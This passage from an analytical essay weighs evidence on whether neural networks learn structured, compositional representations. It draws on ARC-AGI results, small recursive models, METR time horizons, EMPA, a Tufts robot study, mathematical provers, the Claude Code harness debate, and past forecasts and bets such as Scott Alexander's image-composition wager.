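The amount of reasoning per move hardly made a difference with the adapter, but more reasoning generally helped a lot without it. The exception was that no hidden reasoning worked better than a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its reasoning into the notes, which the standard harness keeps.

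So memory was the bottleneck, and Constantin's headline goes too far, because the adapter preserved only the model's own earlier work and contains nothing about the games. By contrast, researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games and then built a harness that supplied a strategy, which worked only where it suited the game. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

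### Networks with a few million weights

In 2025 some very small networks did surprisingly well on the same puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights, about 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. It keeps a current answer and a separate scratch vector. At each of up to 16 steps, it updates the scratch vector several times using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the result to improve the answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

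CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 weights and no earlier training. It starts from random weights on each puzzle and spends about 20 minutes searching for a network that gives the shortest description of the grids. The idealised learner in the theory of length generalisation similarly chooses the simplest solution that fits. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

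These results show that a network does not need billions of weights, or any knowledge of the internet, to infer a new rule from three examples. Recursion may not be the reason these networks succeed, since Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, matched the recursive network with a small ordinary transformer that he trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer of 75 million weights, whose designers gave it information about position in two dimensions and many altered copies of the training puzzles.

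All of them are specialists, with some of the structure of the puzzles in their design or training data. They scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, whereas the large models had come to score nearly as well on both. Cognizant's network dropped from 76% to 17%, and Vakde's from 44% to 7%. Size and broad training may thus matter less for finding one rule than for combining several. But small models are catching up on ARC-AGI-2 too. Faisal reports 35.69% on its public leaderboard for a model of 76 million weights, trained from scratch.

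### Broader measures of speed

Scores on one family of puzzles might have improved unusually fast because so many people worked on them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on a wider set of tasks, most of them in software. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were around an hour in March 2025 and reach up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks.

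A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. The implications for structured representations depend on why the horizon grows. Sinha and colleagues' point about compounding implies that the trend could come entirely from models making the same kinds of mistake less often, without any new way of encoding a problem, since halving the rate of independent fatal errors doubles the horizon. The cause hardly matters for the behavioural reading, because a model that can work for 27 hours has to keep track of a great many parts and roles, whatever its method.

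Developers are also getting more from the same amount of computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth of the training computation it took a year earlier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The history of ARC-AGI is consistent with this, since making models larger did little by itself to raise scores. But "algorithmic" progress includes better data and training methods as well as better network designs, so the sixfold estimate can't be used to tell whether the improvements brought networks closer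 to structured encodings.

The newest of these measures is pretraining loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the words that come next in unseen text. OpenAI published its record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), using its own code as the text. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Forecasters who expected progress to flatten have to explain this. But the faster fall is weak evidence that models are learning structured representations. The planetary transformer of Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits almost perfectly and still produced nonsense when they trained it to output forces.

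### From scores to representations

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence for the behavioural reading. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, in games that were new to it and had no instructions. By contrast, Marcus's complaint about Breakout was that a small change to a familiar game made the network fail. However, the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and nothing happens in them until the player acts.

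A score is much weaker evidence of how a system works internally. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which is a neural network, scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A reader couldn't tell from those two scores which system manipulates explicit symbols.

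Astra's notes are more informative. In one game it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and then wrote a plan in its own shorthand: extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to 2, shorten 8 to 1. This encoding has parts, roles and an order of operations. Under the standard harness the model has to work from its notes on later turns, so they must affect how it plays. But the notes are text, and the representational reading is about the network's vectors. Astra also did far better when it could keep its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize could not see, so the notes must leave out much of what it uses. Settling whether the vectors are structured in this way would take the kind of intervention that McCoy and colleagues performed on an open model.

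In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, as he had urged for nearly a decade. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that it is disappointing to know so little about how the system works. He is right that explicit symbols turned out to be useful. But he had proposed that people supply the symbolic parts, whereas the model made up its own notation for the games, which neither of the two ARC Prize harnesses provided.

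That supports the unaided reading, though how far depends on the set-up. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against the game. Astra designed these programs, but a conventional interpreter executed them, as with the Tower of Hanoi programs.

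### Chollet's reading of the results

Chollet has changed his assessment as the scores have changed. He called o3's December 2024 result a surprising and important step. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that reasoning models still depended on enough knowledge of a subject and a way to check their answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. For the first two versions of ARC-AGI, they thought that the remaining accuracy gap was mostly an engineering problem but that closing the efficiency gap would take new science.

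When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Rapid improvement came within six months. In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize accepts this as meaningful progress towards generalisation and admits that it had expected efficiency in actions to keep separating people from machines. It does not accept that Astra is generally intelligent, and it had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

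Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 a game before bonuses.

By December 2026 the foundation had shifted its emphasis again. According to Faisal, it believes that frontier models can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them, as in recent mathematical proofs, but that they lack invention. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, will test for genuinely new ideas. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked only for the reliable recombination of familiar parts, which is a less demanding requirement.

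## Comparisons with systems that have structure built in

Researchers can test whether a network would have done better with human-supplied symbolic parts by giving the same task to the network and to a system with structure built in. The network's score alone cannot show this. The result of the comparison depends heavily on the knowledge each system started with, which is usually missing from the headline numbers.

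### EMPA, a player that writes down the rules

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), which plays simple video games and is built along the lines that Lake and colleagues had proposed. It uses probability calculations and search instead of a neural network.

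EMPA's guesses about a game are short programs in the Video Game Description Language. A program lists the classes of object and how each one moves, what happens when two objects touch, and the conditions for winning and losing. With ten classes of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA compares the possibilities with Bayes' rule:

p(game | observations) ∝ p(observations | game) × p(game).

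EMPA starts by treating all games as equally likely and assumes that a given kind of contact always has the same effect. A set of rules that explains a collision gets a likelihood of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, and one that doesn't gets ε. If ε were 0.01, a single collision would favour the right rule over a wrong one by 99 to 1. When a rule later fails, EMPA looks for the smallest exception that would explain the failure, such as "the door blocks the player unless the player has a key".

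EMPA can learn a lot from a single contact between two objects, so it explores by planning routes that bring together objects from classes it has not yet seen touch. Whenever the player picks something up, EMPA repeats the tests that involve the player, because an item such as a key may change what happens when the player touches a door.

To plan, EMPA runs its best description of the game as a simulator and searches through possible sequences of moves. If it has to collect every diamond, it rates states higher when fewer diamonds are left and when the player is closer to a diamond. It discards simulated states that contain nothing new, and it plans again when the real game differs from its prediction.

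Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, showing every object as a plain coloured block so that its appearance gave no clue to its purpose. They scored players on how many levels they finished and how few steps they took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 games. Double DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and had not finished the other three after a million.

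One objection to this comparison is that people coded much of the answer into EMPA by hand. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, whereas the network had to start from pixels. EMPA was also told which object it controlled and which objects were walls, and it chose among 14 kinds of interaction. Most importantly, the games were written in the same language that EMPA used for its guesses, so the right answer was nearly always among them. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA could learn to identify the walls and the player with more computation, but they leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits its language less well. They used the network to measure the value of built-in knowledge and did not present it as a serious rival.

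Search is also hard to scale. With five possible moves, there are about 10 million sequences of ten moves and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. EMPA uses shortcuts to avoid searching most of them, but these shortcuts suit games in which winning means collecting or destroying things. Even with the shortcuts, Tsividis and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours of computing per game, partly because their simulator was slow.

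Later systems have language models do some of the work that people did for EMPA. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes a successor that escapes the limits of the game language by having a language model write the rules as a general program. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, extended the idea to two real Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their language model writes many small programs that each predict part of what happens next, and the system multiplies the predictions together:

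p(next state) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next state)^wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight given to program *i*. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), the language model also writes the abstract actions that the planner uses. People still supply the planner and the format, but much less of the content.

### Reasoning models on EMPA's games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) removed the planner as well. It tested eight open-weight reasoning models on twelve games of the same kind, with no simulator and no list of possible interactions.

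| Player | Levels solved | Median steps to win a level again |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, the best reasoning model | 65% | 45 to 88 across the eight models |
| EMPA | 64% | 34 |
| Double DQN | 28% | 189 |

The language models also received a list of the objects with their colours and positions, so they did not have to find the objects in a picture. Their prompt included a general explanation of how grid games work and hints about discovering rules. The comparison with people is rough because people had 60 seconds per level, while the models had a limited number of steps.

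The last column shows a weakness in some language models. After winning a level, people and EMPA usually won it again quickly, while these models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their own reasoning had included a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

Within five years, general training on text had become about as useful on these games as EMPA's hand-written rules. This supports the unaided reading, but nobody outside the companies knows what the training text contained. It may have included descriptions of these games, several of which come from a public competition.

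### The Tufts robot

Robot tasks are harder for networks because they require seeing and moving as well as planning. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of system on a simulated robot arm at Tufts University. Both were tested on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle in Apple's study, with numbered blocks in place of disks.

The first was π0, a vision-language-action model, meaning a network that turns camera images and a written command directly into movements. The researchers trained one version to respond to the single command "Play Towers of Hanoi". A second version received a correct plan, one instruction at a time. The other system, a hybrid, combined a symbolic planner with small networks for controlling the arm.

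The table also gives the success rates expected if moves fail independently, which are p⁷ for three blocks and p¹⁵ for four, where *p* is the success rate for one move.

| Task | Hybrid | π0, one command | π0, correct plan supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Three blocks, predicted | 93% | 38% | 3% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Four blocks, predicted | 86% | 12% | 0.04% |

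On three blocks, the gap between 95% and 34% is about what the difference on single moves would produce if failures were independent. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the network's failures mainly to inaccurate movements, such as repeatedly missing a block, rather than to losing the right sequence. The failures were not truly independent, since games that got past the first few steps usually succeeded, but the result is still little evidence about whether networks can plan.

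In the four-block game, the first block should go to the middle platform, but both versions of π0 moved toward the right-hand one, as they would in the three-block game. The version with a plan did this even though its instruction was correct and it had been trained on placing blocks in the middle. It had apparently learned to choose its first movement from the whole scene instead of from the instruction. The symbolic plan did not fix this failure to recombine familiar parts.

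The hybrid learned without hand-written task rules, as Duggan and colleagues write, but people supplied structure in other forms. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. A person labels each demonstrated skill and compares images to decide which situations are the same. This produces a graph whose nodes are situations and whose edges are moves. A solver then looks for the simplest set of facts and actions that would generate exactly that graph.

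Three blocks on three platforms have 27 legal arrangements. No edge in the graph leads to an arrangement with a larger block on a smaller one, so the solver can infer that such placements are forbidden. The method assumes the graph is complete and free of errors. In the Tufts study, the hybrid's training data included the permitted transitions between arrangements, while π0 received written commands.

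A ready-made planner then works out the moves. The hybrid also had a separately trained block detector, and its controllers received only the positions of the relevant objects relative to the robot's gripper. A controller that learned to pick up a block in one place could therefore do the same elsewhere on the table. This built-in structure is very useful, but it doesn't amount to a theory of the Tower of Hanoi.

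Even so, the hybrid is impressively efficient. It trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking in 34 minutes, while π0 needed 300 demonstrations and more than a day and a half. The hybrid's training used about one-eightieth of the energy needed to train the one-command version of π0. Marcus welcomed the study but concedes that the system is purpose-built, and says he would prefer a general one that could work out what each situation requires.

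Deep learning systems may soon be able to plan without a hand-built component. When Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 pictures of the start and the goal, 84% of its plans were optimal and the rest were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans.

Other robot studies give mixed results. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a vision-language model to pick out a few relevant facts from images and a symbolic search to plan. This solved 90–99.5% of simulated household tasks, far more than the same models solved when they acted directly. Small models with the search were also more reliable than much larger ones without it. But *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) raised an end-to-end network's success on long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6% by adding reinforcement learning. In the Tufts comparison, π0 had only been trained to imitate demonstrations, so the result may have reflected the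 limits of imitation more than those of neural networks.

The Tufts laboratory has also looked for symbols inside a network of this kind. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used probes to read object properties, relations between objects and the state of the current action from OpenVLA's hidden layers. This does not show whether OpenVLA uses that information when it acts.

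### Mathematics

In mathematics, the symbolic part of the best systems shrank in about eighteen months. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, combined a language model with a symbolic program that applied fixed rules of geometry. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the program first deduces everything it can. If that isn't enough, the language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of the third side. A line from the opposite corner to that point divides the triangle into two matching halves, and the program completes the proof. The system solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, and the symbolic program made every deduction.

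AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, gave the neural network a larger share of the work. The network proposed the steps of a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check each step, and it learned from the proofs that passed. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days of computing. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, counts both systems as neurosymbolic, which is correct for the 2024 versions.

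In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit, and human graders marked them. By 2026 language models were settling research problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that if a graph stays connected when any one edge is removed, it has a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was then refuted in October.

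Proof checkers still have a place in this work, but what they contribute depends on when people use them. During a search, a checker can make an unreliable network reliable. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a network has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 99.3%. Without a checker, someone would have to find the few correct proofs among hundreds of wrong ones, and a majority vote would not help. A system that combines a network with a checker is a hybrid, although the network still has to produce every idea.

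A proof checker can also help train a network by rewarding correct proofs. The trained network may then work without the checker. Like the small transformer that Lake and Baroni trained on a stream of artificial grammars, it has no symbolic part, but people supplied the standard of correctness used to train it.

A checker that only verifies a finished proof adds no reasoning ability. Without it, the proof would be the same, but readers would have less reason to trust it. Mathematicians use proof checkers for the same purpose, and nobody considers them hybrid systems as a result.

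### Whether a harness makes a hybrid

Programming assistants are the most contested case. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights. Fortune (2026) reported that the harness provides at least some of the product's capabilities. Infobae reports that the harness has more than 500,000 lines of code, and cites an academic estimate that 98.4% of them are infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

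Marcus described a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points as classical symbolic AI. He argued that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. In a November interview described by Infobae, he accused AI companies of surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 without admitting it.

The charge of concealment is weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about their harnesses. The more interesting disagreement is over whether the model or the harness does the reasoning. In the expert systems of the 1980s, hand-written rules contained the specialist's knowledge. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for businesses, observes that the model now supplies that knowledge, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory but has no knowledge of the subject.

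Whether a system is neurosymbolic depends on what counts as symbolic. If any IF-THEN statement is enough, no purely neural system has ever existed, because every neural network runs inside a conventional program that feeds it data and reads its output. Marcus's earlier proposal was more specific: symbols would handle the abstract reasoning that networks did badly. A rule that asks for permission before deleting a file doesn't do that kind of reasoning.

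Classical code provides guarantees that a model cannot. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to answer in an exact format, and the model scored 93% on OpenAI's own test. It scored 100% only after OpenAI added a rule that blocked any output outside the format. Similarly, a company can tell a model never to refund more than $500, but a limit in the payment program works even when the model doesn't follow the instruction. These rules make a system more dependable, but they don't make the model better at understanding a customer's complaint.

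Experiments can separate the model's contribution from the harness's by changing one and keeping the other fixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial harnesses with METR's default ones. When METR repeatedly resampled its results for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the default harness in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the harness altered a model's success rate by no more than 8 percentage points, although the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

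| Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's default harness to Claude Code | No significant difference in time horizon |
| GPT-5 | METR's default harness to Codex | No significant difference in time horizon |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Discarding its reasoning after each move to keeping it and summarising long histories | From 13.3% to 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Minimal ARC-AGI-3 harness | Best model of March 2026 to best model of November 2026 | From 0.5% to 81.2% |

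The last row is the strongest evidence against Marcus's account, because the score rose by 80 points while the harness stayed the same. The row above it shows that a harness can also matter a great deal, though OpenAI changed only what the model could remember.

None of these experiments removed the harness completely. METR's default harnesses also let models run programs, so the results show that an elaborate harness was no better than a simpler one, but not how well the models would do with no tools. A fuller test would run each model with no tools, with memory alone, with a program interpreter, and with the complete commercial harness. It would also run older models in the newest harness. If they did nearly as well as the new models, Marcus would have strong evidence that classical code was responsible for the progress.

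His argument is strongest about the interpreter, because a model that depends on one does not meet a strict version of the unaided reading. But the model determined what the program should do, whereas people determined this in advance for EMPA and AlphaGeometry.

### The bitter lesson

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code from the harness with each new model. According to Infobae, he added that nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, concerns security, permissions and automatic checks. Marcus replies that such additions are patches and that the field needs to start again.

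Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had described the same pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. The lesson is bitter because researchers found the losing approach more satisfying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly says he has believed since 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the length of training.

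Critics answer that the winning systems still relied on human ingenuity. In a reply, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that people designed the convolution that image networks use. Marcus made a similar point about DeepMind's game-playing programs, which combined learning with a tree search that people built in. Jared Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven most recent gains is also more consistent with this answer than with an explanation based on scale alone.

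Sutton's argument allows more built-in structure than its critics sometimes suggest. He objected to built-in content, such as EMPA's list of interactions or AlphaGeometry's rules, but not to tree search, because he named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from computation. General models caught up with both EMPA and AlphaGeometry within a few years. The Tufts hybrid is still ahead of the network it was tested against, which is consistent with Sutton's prediction that built-in knowledge helps in the short run.

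The lesson is hard to use for a forecast of five to ten years because it gives no date for when the general method will outperform systems with built-in structure. Language models could learn from an enormous stock of text, and mathematics has automatic checkers that can mark millions of attempts. Robots have neither advantage to the same degree. Demonstrations are expensive, and a failed attempt can break something, so a hybrid that learns from 50 examples may stay useful for years after networks can, in principle, do without the built-in structure.

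### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, one of the Turing lecture's three authors, agrees with Marcus that language models alone will not be enough and that machines need models of the world to plan with. When LeCun joined a company focused on reasoning and world models, Marcus wrote in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams* that the move was a complete reversal, and compared the company's plans with his own 2020 blueprint.

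The design that LeCun has advocated since 2022 does not support that description very well. In his joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one network *E* turns an observation *x* into a vector, and a second network *P* predicts how an action *a* will change that vector:

z = E(x), z′ = P(z, a).

To plan, the system predicts the final vector for each of several action sequences and chooses the sequence whose vector is closest to the goal's. It predicts vectors instead of pixels so that it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

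LeCun's design, like EMPA, separates a model from a planner, and Tsividis and colleagues expected any system that learned as quickly as people to benefit from this separation. But EMPA's model consists of named objects and explicit rules, while LeCun's consists of learned vectors. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple tasks, such as picking up and putting down an object, for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data.

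LeCun therefore agrees with Marcus that explicit planning is needed and with Sutton that the content should be learned from data. Such a planner would satisfy the unaided reading more fully than EMPA does, because its designers don't specify what an object is or what happens when two objects collide. Success at moving a single object would not show that the planner's vectors keep objects and their roles separate.

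## Forecasts, surveys and bets, and how they have turned out

Sutton's lesson includes no date, but other researchers have put deadlines or probabilities on their views about deep learning, and some have bet money on them. Most of these forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. A network could learn structured representations, such as binding parts to roles perfectly, and still fall well short of AGI, so these forecasts bear only indirectly on the claim.

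### Expectations from 2018 to 2021

Richard Ngo's *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* (2018) reviews four lines of criticism, including Marcus's ten limits and the SCAN results. In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts recorded three interviews that contain forecasts: *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), *Conversation with Adam Gleave* and *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). Shah and Gleave were doctoral students working on AI safety at Berkeley. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written a book with Marcus. The table also includes a 2021 comment by Shah.

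| Forecaster | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2018 | Neural networks will bring the next breakthroughs, but several objections are far from overcome | No date |
| Shah, 2019 | 30–40% for AGI within two decades by roughly current techniques | 2039 |
| Gleave, 2019 | 10–20% that small variants of current techniques will lead to AGI | No date |
| Davis, 2019 | Would be surprised by human-level AI across the board within 50 years | 2069 |
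| Shah, 2021 | Many human-like skills will emerge from very large networks trained on varied data | No date |

None of these predictions has a horizon of five to ten years, so none can be judged right or wrong at the end of that period, but the reasons behind them are easier to check.

Ngo was "fairly confident" about neural networks, and he was right. His other judgement, that several objections were "quite a long way from being overcome", is vaguer. A language model solved SCAN four years later, with worked examples in its prompt. Ngo had met the same problem in his own project, where he trained capsule networks, a design meant to capture how parts make up a whole, on rotated digits and on digits with inverted colours. They could not recognise digits that were both rotated and inverted. He also expected people to overestimate reinforcement learning in the short run and underestimate it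 in the long run, and this forecast has held up very well. At the time, a leading system needed about 83 hours of play to match people at an Atari game. By the end of 2024, reinforcement learning had produced the reasoning models behind the jump in ARC-AGI scores.

In the interview transcript, which is a better guide than the summary because it has his own words, Shah gives a 30–40% chance of AGI "developed in two decades by current-ish techniques". That figure covers both AGI arriving in time and current techniques being responsible. Dividing it by his 50% chance of AGI within two decades gives a 60–80% chance that current techniques would be responsible if AGI came in time. The summary lists the 30–40% under the 50%, as if it already assumed that AGI had arrived, which would make the chance of both only 15–20%.

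His reasoning is close to the representational reading. He argued that a network trained on a narrow task can succeed using features that work only for that task, while training on a very wide range of tasks should push it towards the features people use, such as objects, causes and three-dimensional space. The later experiments in which variety mattered more than quantity support this argument. He was less sure about the date, and admitted in the interview that he had no good reason to think computing power would grow fast enough.

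Gleave thought there was a 10–20% chance that researchers already had the right algorithms and needed only "a few tricks and more compute". He gave a 40–50% chance to a looser version, in which an AI researcher from 2019 could read a thesis describing AGI without much trouble, even if its algorithms were completely different and perhaps didn't use backpropagation. Shah's "current-ish techniques" fall somewhere between these two versions, so the two men disagreed less than Shah's 60–80% and Gleave's 10–20% suggest.

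The obstacles Gleave listed were memory, transferring skills to new tasks, moving from simulation to real robots, and the amount of data that networks need. He also thought, wrongly, that deep learning was slowing down. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, models now transfer what they know to unfamiliar rules and learn those rules from very little play. Robots still need a lot of data, as the Tufts comparison showed. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, people would disagree about whether a transformer trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing is a small variant of 2019 techniques.

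Davis said he would change his mind if he saw a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it. He thought this would take a major change of direction followed by decades of work, because end-to-end deep learning was not aimed at the problems of meaning and common sense. Language models, which came out of end-to-end deep learning, now routinely answer questions about stories. His 50-year forecast is still open, but part of his reasoning has turned out to be wrong.

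By 2021 Shah had moved to DeepMind. In a comment on the paper by Lake and colleagues, he agreed that machines would need many of the skills it described, but expected them to emerge in very large networks trained on diverse data. He thought this would take "truly mind-boggling amounts of compute" by the standards of the day, and so would be feasible only if hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. He added that some of the improvement might come from a new architecture with an inductive bias towards compositionality.

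This is the most accurate of the five forecasts so far. Many of the skills did emerge, and algorithms improved exponentially. If the sixfold yearly gain estimated by Ho and colleagues had held for five years, each unit of computation would have achieved as much as about 7,800 (6⁵) units did at the start. The new architecture mattered less, since the leading models are still transformers. Shah also suggested that systems like EMPA would need less and less hand-written knowledge as language models took over proposing programs. PoE-World did this four years later.

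### A bet on image generators

The clearest test of a forecast about composition is a $100 bet from June 2022. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out. It could draw spheres, cubes and pyramids in red, blue and yellow, but it tended to mix up their colors and positions. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to disappear within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the problems came from the lack of an internal model of the world and might be as hard to solve as building AGI.

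They agreed on five prompts and a deadline of 1 June 2025. For each prompt, the best model available would make ten pictures. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, counting three successes for Google's Imagen. Imagen would not generate pictures of people, so he had used robots instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had its staff judge the pictures. They accepted only one. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and its basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

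Alexander describes the later rounds in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The dates in the table follow Surge's verdicts up to January 2024 and Alexander's after that.

| Picture | First judged correct |
|---|---|
| Oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | September 2022 |
| Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | January 2024 |
| Digital art of a child in a desert riding a llama with a bell on its tail | December 2024 |
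| 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | June 2025 |
| Stained glass of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth | June 2025 |

Judges still disagreed late in the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five in December 2024, while Alexander gave it three because he thought the fox had no lipstick. Nobody disputed the last round, in which ChatGPT 4o got all five right at the first attempt. The writer Gwern, whom both sides had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

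Alexander won the bet, but his first forecast was wrong, because he predicted "a few months" and it took three years. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of success by the end of 2023 at 90%, and the answer was no. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This forecast scores 0.9², or 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

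The terms were lenient in one respect. If each picture has a chance *q* of being right, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

For q = 7% this is 52%, so a model that got 93% of its pictures wrong would have had about an even chance of winning the whole bet. In 2022 Google's Parti got two prompts right, and a third on its eleventh picture, one past the limit. The last round was much stronger evidence than the terms required, because a model that was right 55% of the time would get five first attempts in a row right only about one time in twenty.

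Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, perhaps with many variations. He asked the same model for a stage with five figures in a fixed order: a person missing an arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

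Memorised prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because Marcus himself reports that the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the five prompts. But Alexander reports that the model could not get everything right when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key.

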